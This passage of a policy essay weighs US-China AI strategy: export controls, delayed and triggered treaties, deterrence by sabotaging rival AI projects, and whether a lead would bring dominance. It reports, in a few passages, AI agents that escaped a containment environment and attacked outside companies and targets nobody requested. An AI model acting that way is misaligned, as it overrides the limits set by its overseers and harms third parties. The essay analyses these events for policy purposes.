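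He instead read China's refusal to import the H20 as a ploy to obtain better chips, and Washington did approve better chips a few months later. If he is right, pressure has already made China bargain, but for more computing power rather than for limits on AI. China can also apply pressure. GZERO Media describes China's retaliation in the 2025 trade war as effective enough to make Trump back down. China's controls on rare earth minerals, which many industries need, remain a threat.

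Pressure can also weaken American leverage by pushing China to make its own chips, which Washington cannot withhold. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment* (2024) supported export controls but warned that relying on them too heavily could reduce American leverage over time. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul makes a related argument about trade as a whole. He argues that China would have less to lose by invading Taiwan if it no longer needed the American economy, and he would restrict only the technology that threatens American security.

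Mallaby's main objection is that the controls deprived the United States of a partner. In 2022, he says, Washington could have asked China to help keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states, but it could hardly do so while treating China as the danger. On a recent visit, he found Chinese researchers and executives debating how to keep AI in line with human intentions, which suggested that the country was not indifferent to safety.

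McGuire answers that managing AI jointly with China would be much riskier than holding a large advantage, and that Beijing regards arms control as something America used to defeat the Soviet Union. He also thinks rivals can cooperate on narrow safety matters while they continue to compete. During the Cold War, the United States quietly worked with Moscow on locks that stop anyone from using a stolen nuclear weapon.

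Events in late 2026 partly support McGuire. Washington and Beijing kept discussing how to warn each other of AI incidents while the United States organised its supply-chain coalition. But War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* points out that these arrangements would not restrain AI development and include no verification. The discussions show that a rival under pressure will still talk, and his plan needs much more than that.

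### What a stronger leader would agree to

If the United States were two years ahead, it would still have reasons to want China to sign an agreement. It would not want a Chinese company to release a model that helped terrorists make a biological weapon, and McGuire notes that the best open models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall, come from China. But these concerns give the United States no reason to bind itself, and McGuire promises China only "modest constraints" on American AI while admitting that China would have little leverage.

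The 1987 missile treaty suggests that a stronger power may accept real obligations. The United States gave up hundreds of its own missiles and let inspectors in, but it did so to remove a much larger Soviet force. The Soviet Union also kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy the United States. If China fell two years behind in AI, it would still have its nuclear weapons, but it would have fewer AI capabilities that the United States wanted to trade for. It might also be unable to trust a much stronger partner's promises.

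The leader might instead restrain itself without a treaty by using its extra months for safety research, but McGuire's plan doesn't guarantee that it would. In September he described reducing the risks of AI as a crucial aim for both countries but secondary to leadership, and he told Mallaby that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. If every extra month is valuable for its own sake, the leader will always have a reason not to give one up for safety research.

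A national lead is also shared among competing companies. The best American company could be two years ahead of China but only weeks ahead of its nearest American rival, and it would then feel almost as much pressure to hurry as it does now. Domestic law could slow all of them together. McGuire favours American rules for open models, but concedes that the political system has yet to grapple with the problem. His best reply would be that a country needs a lead before it can give some of it up to slow down, and that a later president may be more cautious. Export controls can't ensure that American politics will produce such a president.

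### A lead in place of a treaty

Some people who want a larger lead don't want an agreement at any point. Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) recounts that Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in September 2026, then told the United Nations that he rejected any scheme for global control. The National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, argued in July that China wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. McGuire, by contrast, thinks China is deeply suspicious of arms control, but he also expects it to cheat.

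Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, contrasts the last two American administrations. The Biden administration treated AI as a race that a country could lead but not necessarily win, so it made sense to keep an advantage while working with China on shared dangers. The Trump administration treats it as a race with a winner. On this view, an agreement is at best temporarily convenient, and selling chips can even help the US win if it makes the rest of the world run on American technology.

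Whether the United States intends to negotiate later or never matters most to China, which cannot tell the difference from tight controls alone. If Chinese leaders suspect that the United States will never negotiate, pressure gives them reason to build rather than bargain. McGuire's plan makes this suspicion harder to remove because it keeps export controls out of the talks, so China cannot earn relief from them by making concessions.

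Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, proposes a different use of similar leverage. He argues that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. China could avoid the pressure by agreeing, but the United States would have to offer terms that did not lock in its lead.

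## The cases for setting limits later, and for deterrence instead of a treaty

McGuire would delay limits on AI until the United States has a bigger lead. Others would delay them until AI shows clear signs of serious danger, and meanwhile build the means of slowing it down. More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked for this in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026. The signers, who included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

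"Automated" means AI systems taking over the research that produces better AI systems. This process, known as recursive self-improvement, could speed up progress until people no longer have time to check the results.

The request commits nobody to slowing down, which probably helps explain why so many people signed. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's endorsement, which says that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. A company can believe that and still train its next model as fast as possible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was nearly as tentative after his company's agents broke into two outside companies that July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports him saying that the industry "may have to" pace development so that society has time to prepare.

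The signers argue for acting now because the tools take a long time to build. Zvi argues that if companies and governments lay no groundwork, they will either fail to coordinate when they need to or have to use much worse methods. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, likewise think their preferred way of pacing AI will be impossible without preparation. They propose that governments specify in advance when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed that threshold would have incentives to move its resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

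Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, aren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm, so they want preparations that would have few downsides even if the danger never appeared and would not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage. These include preliminary diplomacy, research on verification, and extending the American lead over China to buy time and increase leverage. They agree with McGuire about extending the lead, but they would start laying the groundwork for an agreement before the lead is large.

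### Amodei's three steps

Amodei thinks the time to slow down has already come. In September 2026 he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents in the July break-ins had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet.

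He saw little sense in pausing in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently or deceive anyone well. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much better research subjects, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. This is a good argument for late limits in general. If safety research is more productive on models that resemble the dangerous ones, an extra year is more useful near the end than at the start, though a leading country will also find that year hardest to give up.

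Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This would need government help, partly because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
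- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, describes four levels within the third step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei doesn't want a full pause now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build it first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He proposed American legislation instead, including speed limits and mandatory evaluators, while the government pursued talks with China and maintained export controls.

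The column objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. These aims conflict less than they seem to, because export controls might restore some of the lead that slowing down uses up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he made any slowdown conditional on China not pulling ahead. But the United States would then be asking China to limit its pace of AI development while cutting off its chips, and China could reasonably suspect that both measures were meant to preserve the American lead.

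A speed limit is also hard to define. Amodei's model is SALT, the talks in which Washington and Moscow agreed to cap their missile launchers in 1972. The New Indian Express points out that satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre training its own successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions. The limit would need a way to measure speed that nobody has built. This supports the signers' request for better tools, but it also means that countries could not yet sign an agreement on Amodei's third level.

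Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions an assumption Amodei has to make, that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. If alignment is much harder than Amodei assumes, as MIRI believes, approaching superintelligence somewhat more slowly leads to the same outcome.

### Treaties with a trigger

Governments could also sign now and let the limits take effect later. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a conditional treaty between Xi and Trump that would forbid unsafe AI but restrict development only when models were close to being able to pose global threats. A worldwide network of AI safety institutes, enlarged to include China, would decide whether a model was safe. The proposal extends the "if-then" commitments that several AI companies have made to adopt particular safeguards if their models reach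 particular capabilities.

Agreeing on a trigger in advance is attractive for two reasons. Governments would consent while neither knew whose model would set it off, and they would not give up useful AI because of a guess about its harms. In Collingridge's terms, they would agree on the procedure early but wait for the facts before applying it.

The trigger may come too late. In Gan's model, the second half of AI's progress toward surpassing human scientists takes only about three months, so a trigger at the halfway mark would leave that long to confirm the result, inform both governments and stop the work. Fist and colleagues report that AI's capabilities in cybersecurity are doubling every five months. At that rate, models would become four times as capable at cybersecurity during a ten-month argument over whether one had crossed a threshold.

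Such an argument is likely, because the first country to reach the trigger would usually be the leader. It would have to stop on the word of foreign experts when its lead was most valuable, while a follower could accept the same rule and lose little immediately. The leader would therefore have a strong motive to say that its model was still safe, or to avoid the tests that would show otherwise.

Americans already argue about who should evaluate AI companies in their own country. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and investigated the July break-ins, receives money from a funder whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. It adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. The New Indian Express notes that bank examiners, whom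 Amodei cites as a precedent, work for the regulator, while AI companies choose and hire their own evaluators. Beijing would have far more reason than an American magazine to doubt these evaluators' findings.

Supporters can answer that governments could allow for these delays by setting the trigger well below the danger level and having development stop automatically while experts argue. Any delay would then hold back the company that wanted to continue. This would help a great deal, but today's models might already have crossed a trigger low enough to leave a year for argument. The treaty would then be the kind of early limit its supporters had hoped to put off.

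### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A government that slows its own companies has to worry that its rival will exploit the delay. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* relays an argument that there are only two ways to prevent this: a treaty with China that both sides can verify and enforce, or action to "degrade, deter, disrupt" China's ability to build AI. The best-known plan for deterrence comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

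Suppose the United States starts a project to build superintelligence. If the project succeeds and the United States keeps control of the AI, it can dominate China. If it loses control, the AI may endanger everyone, including China. China therefore has reason to stop the project in either case, and it has to act before the project is finished.

China would also have several ways to act. Its spies could find out what the project was doing, and hackers or insiders could secretly sabotage a training run. If that failed, China could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply and, as a last resort, use missiles. The authors think sabotage is fairly easy because a frontier AI project depends on large, fragile facilities and on companies that guard their secrets poorly.

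The United States has little reason to make a bid for dominance if it expects China to disable it, and the same is true of China if it expects this from the United States. Neither country has signed anything or trusts the other. The paper describes this as the current situation between the great powers, but also argues that governments should maintain it deliberately.

Deterrence of this kind works only while each country can still cripple the other's project, so it has to succeed before anyone is dominant. It is also a reason to reject McGuire's kind of plan if the intended lead is very large, because a government that openly pursued a monopoly on superintelligence would invite sabotage. The paper is also sceptical of a moratorium that nobody could verify.

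MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence most in what triggers a response. Everyone would know that a nuclear attack had happened. Under MAIM, a country has to attack first, over something its rival has not yet built, and has to decide how close its rival can get before it attacks. The clearest candidate for a red line in the MAIM proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems rapidly carry out AI research by themselves. But automation happens gradually. Amodei believes the process has already started across the industry, and no country seems to have threatened a data centre because of it.

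Red lines are even harder because the same AI systems have commercial and military uses. In their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are so closely connected and often work identically. They want leading states and companies to form a cartel that makes military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware. Without some such measure, a rival watching a large training run could not easily tell whether it was for a commercial product or a bid for dominance.

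Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that governments should tell each other in advance what they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They also suggest that countries let each other see enough of what happens in their data centres to avoid mistakes, perhaps with AI inspectors that could check for violations without revealing commercial secrets. These precautions are sensible, but two countries that have agreed on red lines and inspections have gone a long way towards the kind of AI agreement that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary.

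Hidden projects are another difficulty, because a country cannot sabotage a project it hasn't found. Better algorithms might let a rival do more with fewer chips or spread the work over many sites. In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that a serious bid for superintelligence would be hard to hide from a determined intelligence service. That seems right while such a bid takes enormous data centres and hundreds of skilled employees, but detection becomes less reliable as the necessary computing power falls. That decline is also the main threat to verifying a treaty.

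Sabotage could also lead to war. Under the deterrence proposal, a country would escalate in steps, trying covert disruption long before it considered missiles. Data centres would be built far from cities to protect civilians. These measures would reduce the number of people killed in an attack, but they would not ensure that it stayed limited. A nuclear-armed government that lost its most valuable industrial sites might retaliate, whatever its rival had announced beforehand.

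Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, divides the ways to avert attacks on AI projects into defence, threats of retaliation, and reassurance. Threats of retaliation are hard to make credible when nobody can be sure who carried out an attack. That uncertainty makes it easier for a country to sabotage its rival without starting a war, but it also weakens covert sabotage as a deterrent, because the rival may blame the wrong country or mistake an ordinary fault for an attack.

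Mueller also thinks that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, even when those beliefs are wrong. A government might strike because it wrongly thought its rival was close to dominance. Or it might not strike because it thought superintelligence was fantasy, which would let a country that understood the technology better go ahead undeterred. MAIM needs both governments to be alarmed by the same things at roughly the same time. Plan A needed this too, but under that plan a misjudgement would first have led to a quarrel between regulators.

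MAIM also requires each side to leave its most valuable AI projects open to sabotage indefinitely. A country that buries its data centres and guards its secrets well is protected from attack, and so is free to race. Governments will want to remove these weaknesses anyway, because thieves and terrorists can exploit them too, and without a treaty no government is obliged to leave them in place.

### Getting through the dangerous period quickly

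Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, opposes both slowing AI down and threatening the projects that build it. In her contribution to Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain approach to AGI, when governments don't know what their rivals have or intend. They tend to assume the worst and prepare against each other's preparations. Limits that slowed development would, in her view, prolong that period.

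Kreps expects AGI itself to help, for example by modeling how a blockade would affect a rival's politics or how an opponent would interpret a military exercise. Governments and companies would build their own simulators but agree on common ways to test them and present the results. Two governments with similar forecasts of a crisis would be less likely to go to war by accident. Participation would be voluntary, which she considers more flexible than an agreement imposed from above.

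Her historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The example fits her argument about uncertainty well but her argument about speed poorly. The confusion came after nuclear weapons had arrived and lasted well over a decade, so a faster arrival would not have avoided it.

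Miles Brundage makes the opposing case in the same collection. He says companies are already cutting corners on safety in their hurry, and expects the consequences to get worse as the models improve and armed forces adopt them. The editors add that competition might make countries less willing to be open. This is a serious problem for Kreps, who assumes that governments can observe their rivals' test results and the scale of their training. She admits that a country may lose out by being open while its rival is secretive, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy.

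She replies that openness can grow in small steps. Records of computing power and patterns of energy use can show what a country is doing without intrusive inspections, and even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake. But these measures would reduce uncertainty just as well if AI progressed slowly. Most of the benefit she attributes to speed seems to come from transparency.

Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Hurrying through the uncertain period makes more sense if the alternative is a generation of suspicion. Brundage, by contrast, forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. If he is roughly right, the uncertain period will be short whatever governments do, and they have little to gain by shortening it.

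### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone is about to become dominant. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. After a better model is built, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work around them. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

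They also separate intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world. People have always used technology to gain power, but an AI system does not automatically acquire it by being very good at thinking. Companies and governments can limit what a system has access to, monitor it and keep people in charge of important decisions. On this view, a country with the best model must still do most of the work of becoming stronger, and its rivals can see it doing that work.

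Narayanan and Kapoor therefore consider drastic measures against superintelligence a mistake. They argue that restricting AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and make society depend on those companies never failing. They prefer resilience, which includes better defences against hacking and disease, more evidence about how people use AI, and rules for particular industries. Much of this is worth doing even if they are wrong about the pace of change.

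Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest in the two areas that matter most to a treaty. They explicitly exclude military AI, although armed forces might adopt a decisive technology much faster than hospitals do. AI research itself also has few of the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere, since an AI company can use its newest model to help build the next one without persuading cautious customers or waiting for a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that even a much better model would still face all the usual obstacles outside the company. This is a good reply for the economy as a whole, but it is less convincing for hacking, because attackers don't need anyone's permission to deploy anything.

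The July break-ins are also evidence against their view that ordinary safeguards will keep AI under control, since OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment built to contain them. But the company found out and could tighten its controls, as engineers do after other accidents. The incident doesn't show whether the next failure will be as easy to survive.

### How much warning each view needs

People who would wait before imposing limits are relying on having time to act after the first convincing sign of danger, and some of them need more time than others.

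A triggered treaty needs the most preparation. It also needs perhaps six months of warning, if experts took two months to confirm that a model was dangerous and governments took four to agree on a response. Those figures are illustrative, but they are optimistic for two rivals with a great deal at stake. Gan's scenario leaves three months. Amodei's forecast of six to 12 months before a far more destructive incident would be just enough, provided that everybody recognised the July break-ins as the warning. Some plainly didn't, as The New Indian Express recounts that Trump had called the fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's essay.

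Sabotage could work with much less notice than a treaty, because one government can prepare it in advance and order it alone. A few weeks' warning might be enough for a cyberattack. But the warning has to come from inside the rival's project, where the rival is trying to hide the evidence, and the follower needs a new warning before each attack. Disabling one training run gains the follower only the months its rival needs to repair the damage.

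Kreps's argument works only if rivals can see the approach to AGI as it happens. If a single company makes the decisive advance in secret, moving faster gives other governments less time to understand it, and the uncertainty she fears will be greatest just as the technology arrives.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on having years of warning. Governments would have that long if AI can become dangerous only as fast as people adopt it, because they could watch the harms develop and correct their rules along the way. But if automated research can produce a decisive military or cyber capability before the rest of society has adopted it, most of the warning will have to come from the laboratories, and the warning period will be much shorter.

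## Would the first country to reach AGI dominate, and for how long?

Each position on when to regulate AI rests on an assumption about what the first country to build AGI would gain. Supporters of an early agreement fear that it would dominate all other countries, perhaps permanently, while Fearon, Narayanan and Kapoor expect its rivals to hold out or catch up. To dominate, a country would have to turn a lead of months into a far larger gap in capability, and then use that capability to gain power over rivals who were trying to stop it.

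### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of AI models into one index of capability. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Those data end in early 2026. Epoch has since put the gap between China's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The gap could grow to about nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and American models become harder to copy.

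Tests of single models give a wider range of estimates. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's technical paper put the gap at three to six months, the Council on Foreign Relations notes. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested only cyber tasks, found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reports.

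The British study compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep to themselves. On Epoch's index, open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three in an earlier estimate. People easily confuse this lag with the national gap, which is how far one government is behind another, because most of the strongest open models are Chinese. The open-versus-closed lag indicates how soon everybody else, including third countries and criminals, can get something close to what the leader has.

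Any estimate of the gap in months is also less exact than it looks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that companies release models in steps, so there is rarely an American model with the same score as a given Chinese one. The estimate therefore depends on whether an analyst uses the next American model above, the next one below, or a fitted trend line. Epoch's four-month gap for open models corresponds to about eight points on its index, but OpenAI took more than eight months to gain that many, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

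The size of the gap depends even more on the choice of test. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that the best Chinese models were only 3 percent behind on the LiveBench test in October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat the best American models at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But it was well behind when the British and American institutes tested it on offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A government worried about dominance should care much more about the hacking result. Seven months is a reasonable working estimate of the gap between released models, but nobody outside the companies knows how far apart the unreleased ones are.

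### How seven months could become six years

A lead of that size could become decisive if AI took over AI research. Suppose the leader automates its research and progress becomes ten times faster, while the follower reaches the same point seven months later. In those seven months, the leader would make progress that would have taken 70 months, or nearly six years, at the old pace. If automation only doubled the speed, that figure would be 14 months. With the shortest and longest gaps in Epoch's data, 4 and 14 months, the tenfold speedup would give 40 and 140 months of progress.

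The lead is still seven months in both cases. Once the follower has automated its research, it goes through the same stages seven months later, and if progress eventually levels off, the follower catches up. So this advantage is temporary unless the leader uses the interval to stop the follower or keeps some lasting advantage, such as far more chips.

The tenfold case also assumes that all the inputs to AI progress speed up equally, but automated researchers could improve algorithms much faster than anyone could build data centres. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so reaching a given level of capability takes a third as much computing power as it did a year before. The computing power used in training has meanwhile grown four- to fivefold a year. The paper treats both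 as contributing to capability in the same way. If algorithms improved ten times faster and computing power kept growing at its old rate, overall progress would be a little under five times faster, and the leader would gain about 34 months instead of 70. If algorithms improved only twice as fast, the leader would gain about ten months.

### The evidence for a speed-up

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether faster progress could sustain itself. Better algorithms make a more capable model, and the model helps to find still better algorithms, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Their test is the product of three quantities:

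- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much a more capable model adds to research effort
- how much better algorithms add to a model's capability.

If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even with the same staff and chips, but if it is below 1, the speed-up fades.

Cunningham and colleagues put the first quantity at about 1, since research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year. They take the last from studies of how capability rises with computing power. Together, these values imply that the feedback can sustain itself only if each extra point on Epoch's index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the real figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, which makes the product about 0.6. They conclude that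 the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but is getting stronger and might reach that point in the near future.

They stress that this calculation is rough. Technical workers in one survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model put the figure at about four. Nobody has tested these claims in a controlled trial. The estimate could also be too generous. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used for coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than algorithms are improving, each unit of effort yields less than the calculation assumes.

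The evidence does not yet support even the twofold case, since Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress. Individual productivity may still have risen a lot, because an engineer who writes code four times faster still has to wait for experiments to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs.

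These figures describe AI that assists researchers. Full automation might have a much larger effect, or it might produce only what the paper calls a growth spurt. If AI speeds up one of two necessary parts of the work, the other soon limits overall progress. Efficiency gains also have a ceiling, since a program that already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency can only become twice as efficient. A spurt would help the leader for a while and then let the follower narrow the gap.

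Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI may improve very quickly at tasks where it can easily check its answers, such as making code run faster, without improving nearly as much at running a factory. The leader could therefore get years ahead in AI research but only months ahead in the capabilities it would need to defeat a rival.

### Theft, copying and sabotage

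In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that reaching AGI first would be enough for a country to dominate. AI may improve in many small steps, none of them decisive, so that a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. People who favour racing tend to imagine instead a level of AI that gives its owner power over anyone at the level below. If progress is gradual, a country would have to stay far ahead to dominate, and a follower has several ways to prevent that.

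A follower could steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally placed at level two or three, and reaching four or five would take much more than a few months of quick fixes. If automation made research ten times faster, a follower that stole the model two months after the leader automated its research would gain 20 months' worth of progress at once, along with the automated researchers needed to make more.

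If China stole American models, it would still need chips to run them. With the United States holding roughly 16 times as much computing power, a stolen model could do far less research in China than in the United States. Theft might nearly close the gap in what the two countries knew how to build, but the United States could still improve its models faster.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model of several research organisations to show that copying between them can also make the field as a whole start to accelerate by itself, even though none of them could do so alone. If so, leaks would speed up both countries, and a leader that stopped them might slow its own progress too.

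A follower that expected to be left behind could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres, as the MAIM proposal describes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no AI developer could currently withstand a determined attack of this kind, though AI might eventually strengthen defences more than it helps attackers.

They see the intelligence explosion itself as a further obstacle to dominance. A country is dominant only if it controls its most powerful AI systems. An explosion fast enough to create an overwhelming lead would also leave the least time to check that those systems were safe, so the most likely route to dominance is also a likely way for the leader to lose control of them. This is a good reason to doubt that the leader would benefit from winning the race, but the follower would be exposed to the same uncontrolled AI.

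### Factories and armed forces

Even a securely held superintelligence would need some means of acting on the world, such as armed forces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's view that militaries are unlikely to turn advances in AI into dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast AI could help manufacture them.

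China may be the stronger country at this stage. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, reports that China leads in robots and that AI systems succeeded at only about 12 percent of real-world robot tasks. An American AI six years ahead might design a much better drone, but China might still build more drones in the first year. China's advantage would matter less if the leader could win mainly with software, by disabling an enemy's communications or power supply. The tests of hacking therefore deserve more attention than average scores, and a narrow acceleration could still be dangerous if it included cyberattacks.

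### Nuclear deterrence

Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues most directly challenges the idea of AI dominance. He argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or build a perfect defence against those that survived. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead, while the attacker could never test its whole plan under real conditions.

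The lack of testing is the most persuasive part of this argument, because better AI would not solve it. Six years of extra progress might produce sensors that could find submarines or software that could penetrate a command system. But a simulated attack is only as accurate as the leader's knowledge of its rival's hidden weapons, and the first real attempt would put the leader's own cities at risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that a very large lead might undermine deterrence through new weapons or much better strategic decisions. To undermine deterrence, the leader would probably need both a nearly tenfold speed-up and enough time to build what its AI designed.

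Nuclear weapons deter conquest better than they deter other threats. A country that led in AGI could still take over a nuclear-armed rival's export markets, win away its allies and penetrate its computer networks, and no government is likely to start a nuclear war over any one of these. Fearon himself worries about mass subversion, in which AI helps to undermine a society's cohesion. He discusses it mainly as a threat from individuals and small groups, but a state could use the same methods without launching an attack that clearly justified a nuclear response.

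Most countries have no nuclear weapons of their own. The leading country could therefore dominate much of the world even if China or Russia could still destroy the leader. That would fall short of Bostrom's definition, but the difference might matter little to the countries being dominated.

### What the doubts do to the case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show what these doubts imply by scoring the outcomes for each country. On the view they oppose, a country that races alone gets 4 and the one that holds back gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2, so racing is better whatever the other country does. They lower the score for a mutual race to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the score for racing alone to 3 because dominance is less certain than it seems. With these scores, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

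The numbers only rank the outcomes, as they acknowledge. Racing alone and mutual restraint now score the same, so a government even slightly more confident of dominance would again prefer racing alone. Their argument does show that much of the case for racing depends on the winner becoming dominant, which nobody has shown would happen.

### Whether anyone could tell in time

AI companies could answer part of this question by publishing more about their research. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. There are no public data on how much computing power goes to running AI systems that do research. Even a survey would help, such as one asking managers how much faster they would progress with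 twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

Such figures would show whether the tenfold case was becoming plausible, but they might arrive late. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* presents a model in which AI development can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and can also move very fast without being self-amplifying. A rival that watched only released models' scores could therefore miss the change or think it had happened when it had not. Inspectors with access to the companies' research records would have a better chance of judging correctly.

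No such record would show whether the leader could overcome its rivals, because that depends as much on the rivals' hidden weapons and defences as on the leader's AI. The only full test is to attack. A leader could wrongly believe it was dominant, or a follower could wrongly believe this of the leader and, as Mueller warns, attack because of it. Governments that planned to negotiate just before one of them became dominant could not reliably tell when that was.

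## Does a lead strengthen a negotiator or make its promises unbelievable?

A government that somehow knew it would soon be dominant could still offer its rival a generous deal. But the rival would have to judge whether the government would honor the deal a few years later, when the rival could no longer punish it for cheating. This is the commitment problem, and it threatens any promise that must be kept after one side becomes dominant.

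A lead makes the follower's promises easier to believe, because a stronger leader can detect and punish a breach. This is one of McGuire's reasons for wanting a longer lead. But a lead also makes the leader's promises harder to believe, because the follower is less able to punish the leader for breaking them.

### Why a rising power cannot reassure its rival

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because war destroys things both sides value, two states that can foresee how a war would end should both prefer to agree on a similar outcome without fighting. A good explanation of war therefore has to show what prevents the agreement. One obstacle is that governments hide or exaggerate their strength to get better terms. Another is that even governments that know each other's strength perfectly may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

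In Fearon's model of the second obstacle, a rising state and a declining state divide something valuable in every period. The rising state makes a demand, and the declining state accepts it or fights. The rising state's chance of winning a war is p₁ at first and a higher p₂ from the next period on. Once it is stronger, it will demand as much as the other would concede rather than fight, and no authority above the two states can hold it to an earlier promise. The most it can do to keep the peace is to give up everything in the first period, while it is still weak. The declining state attacks anyway if

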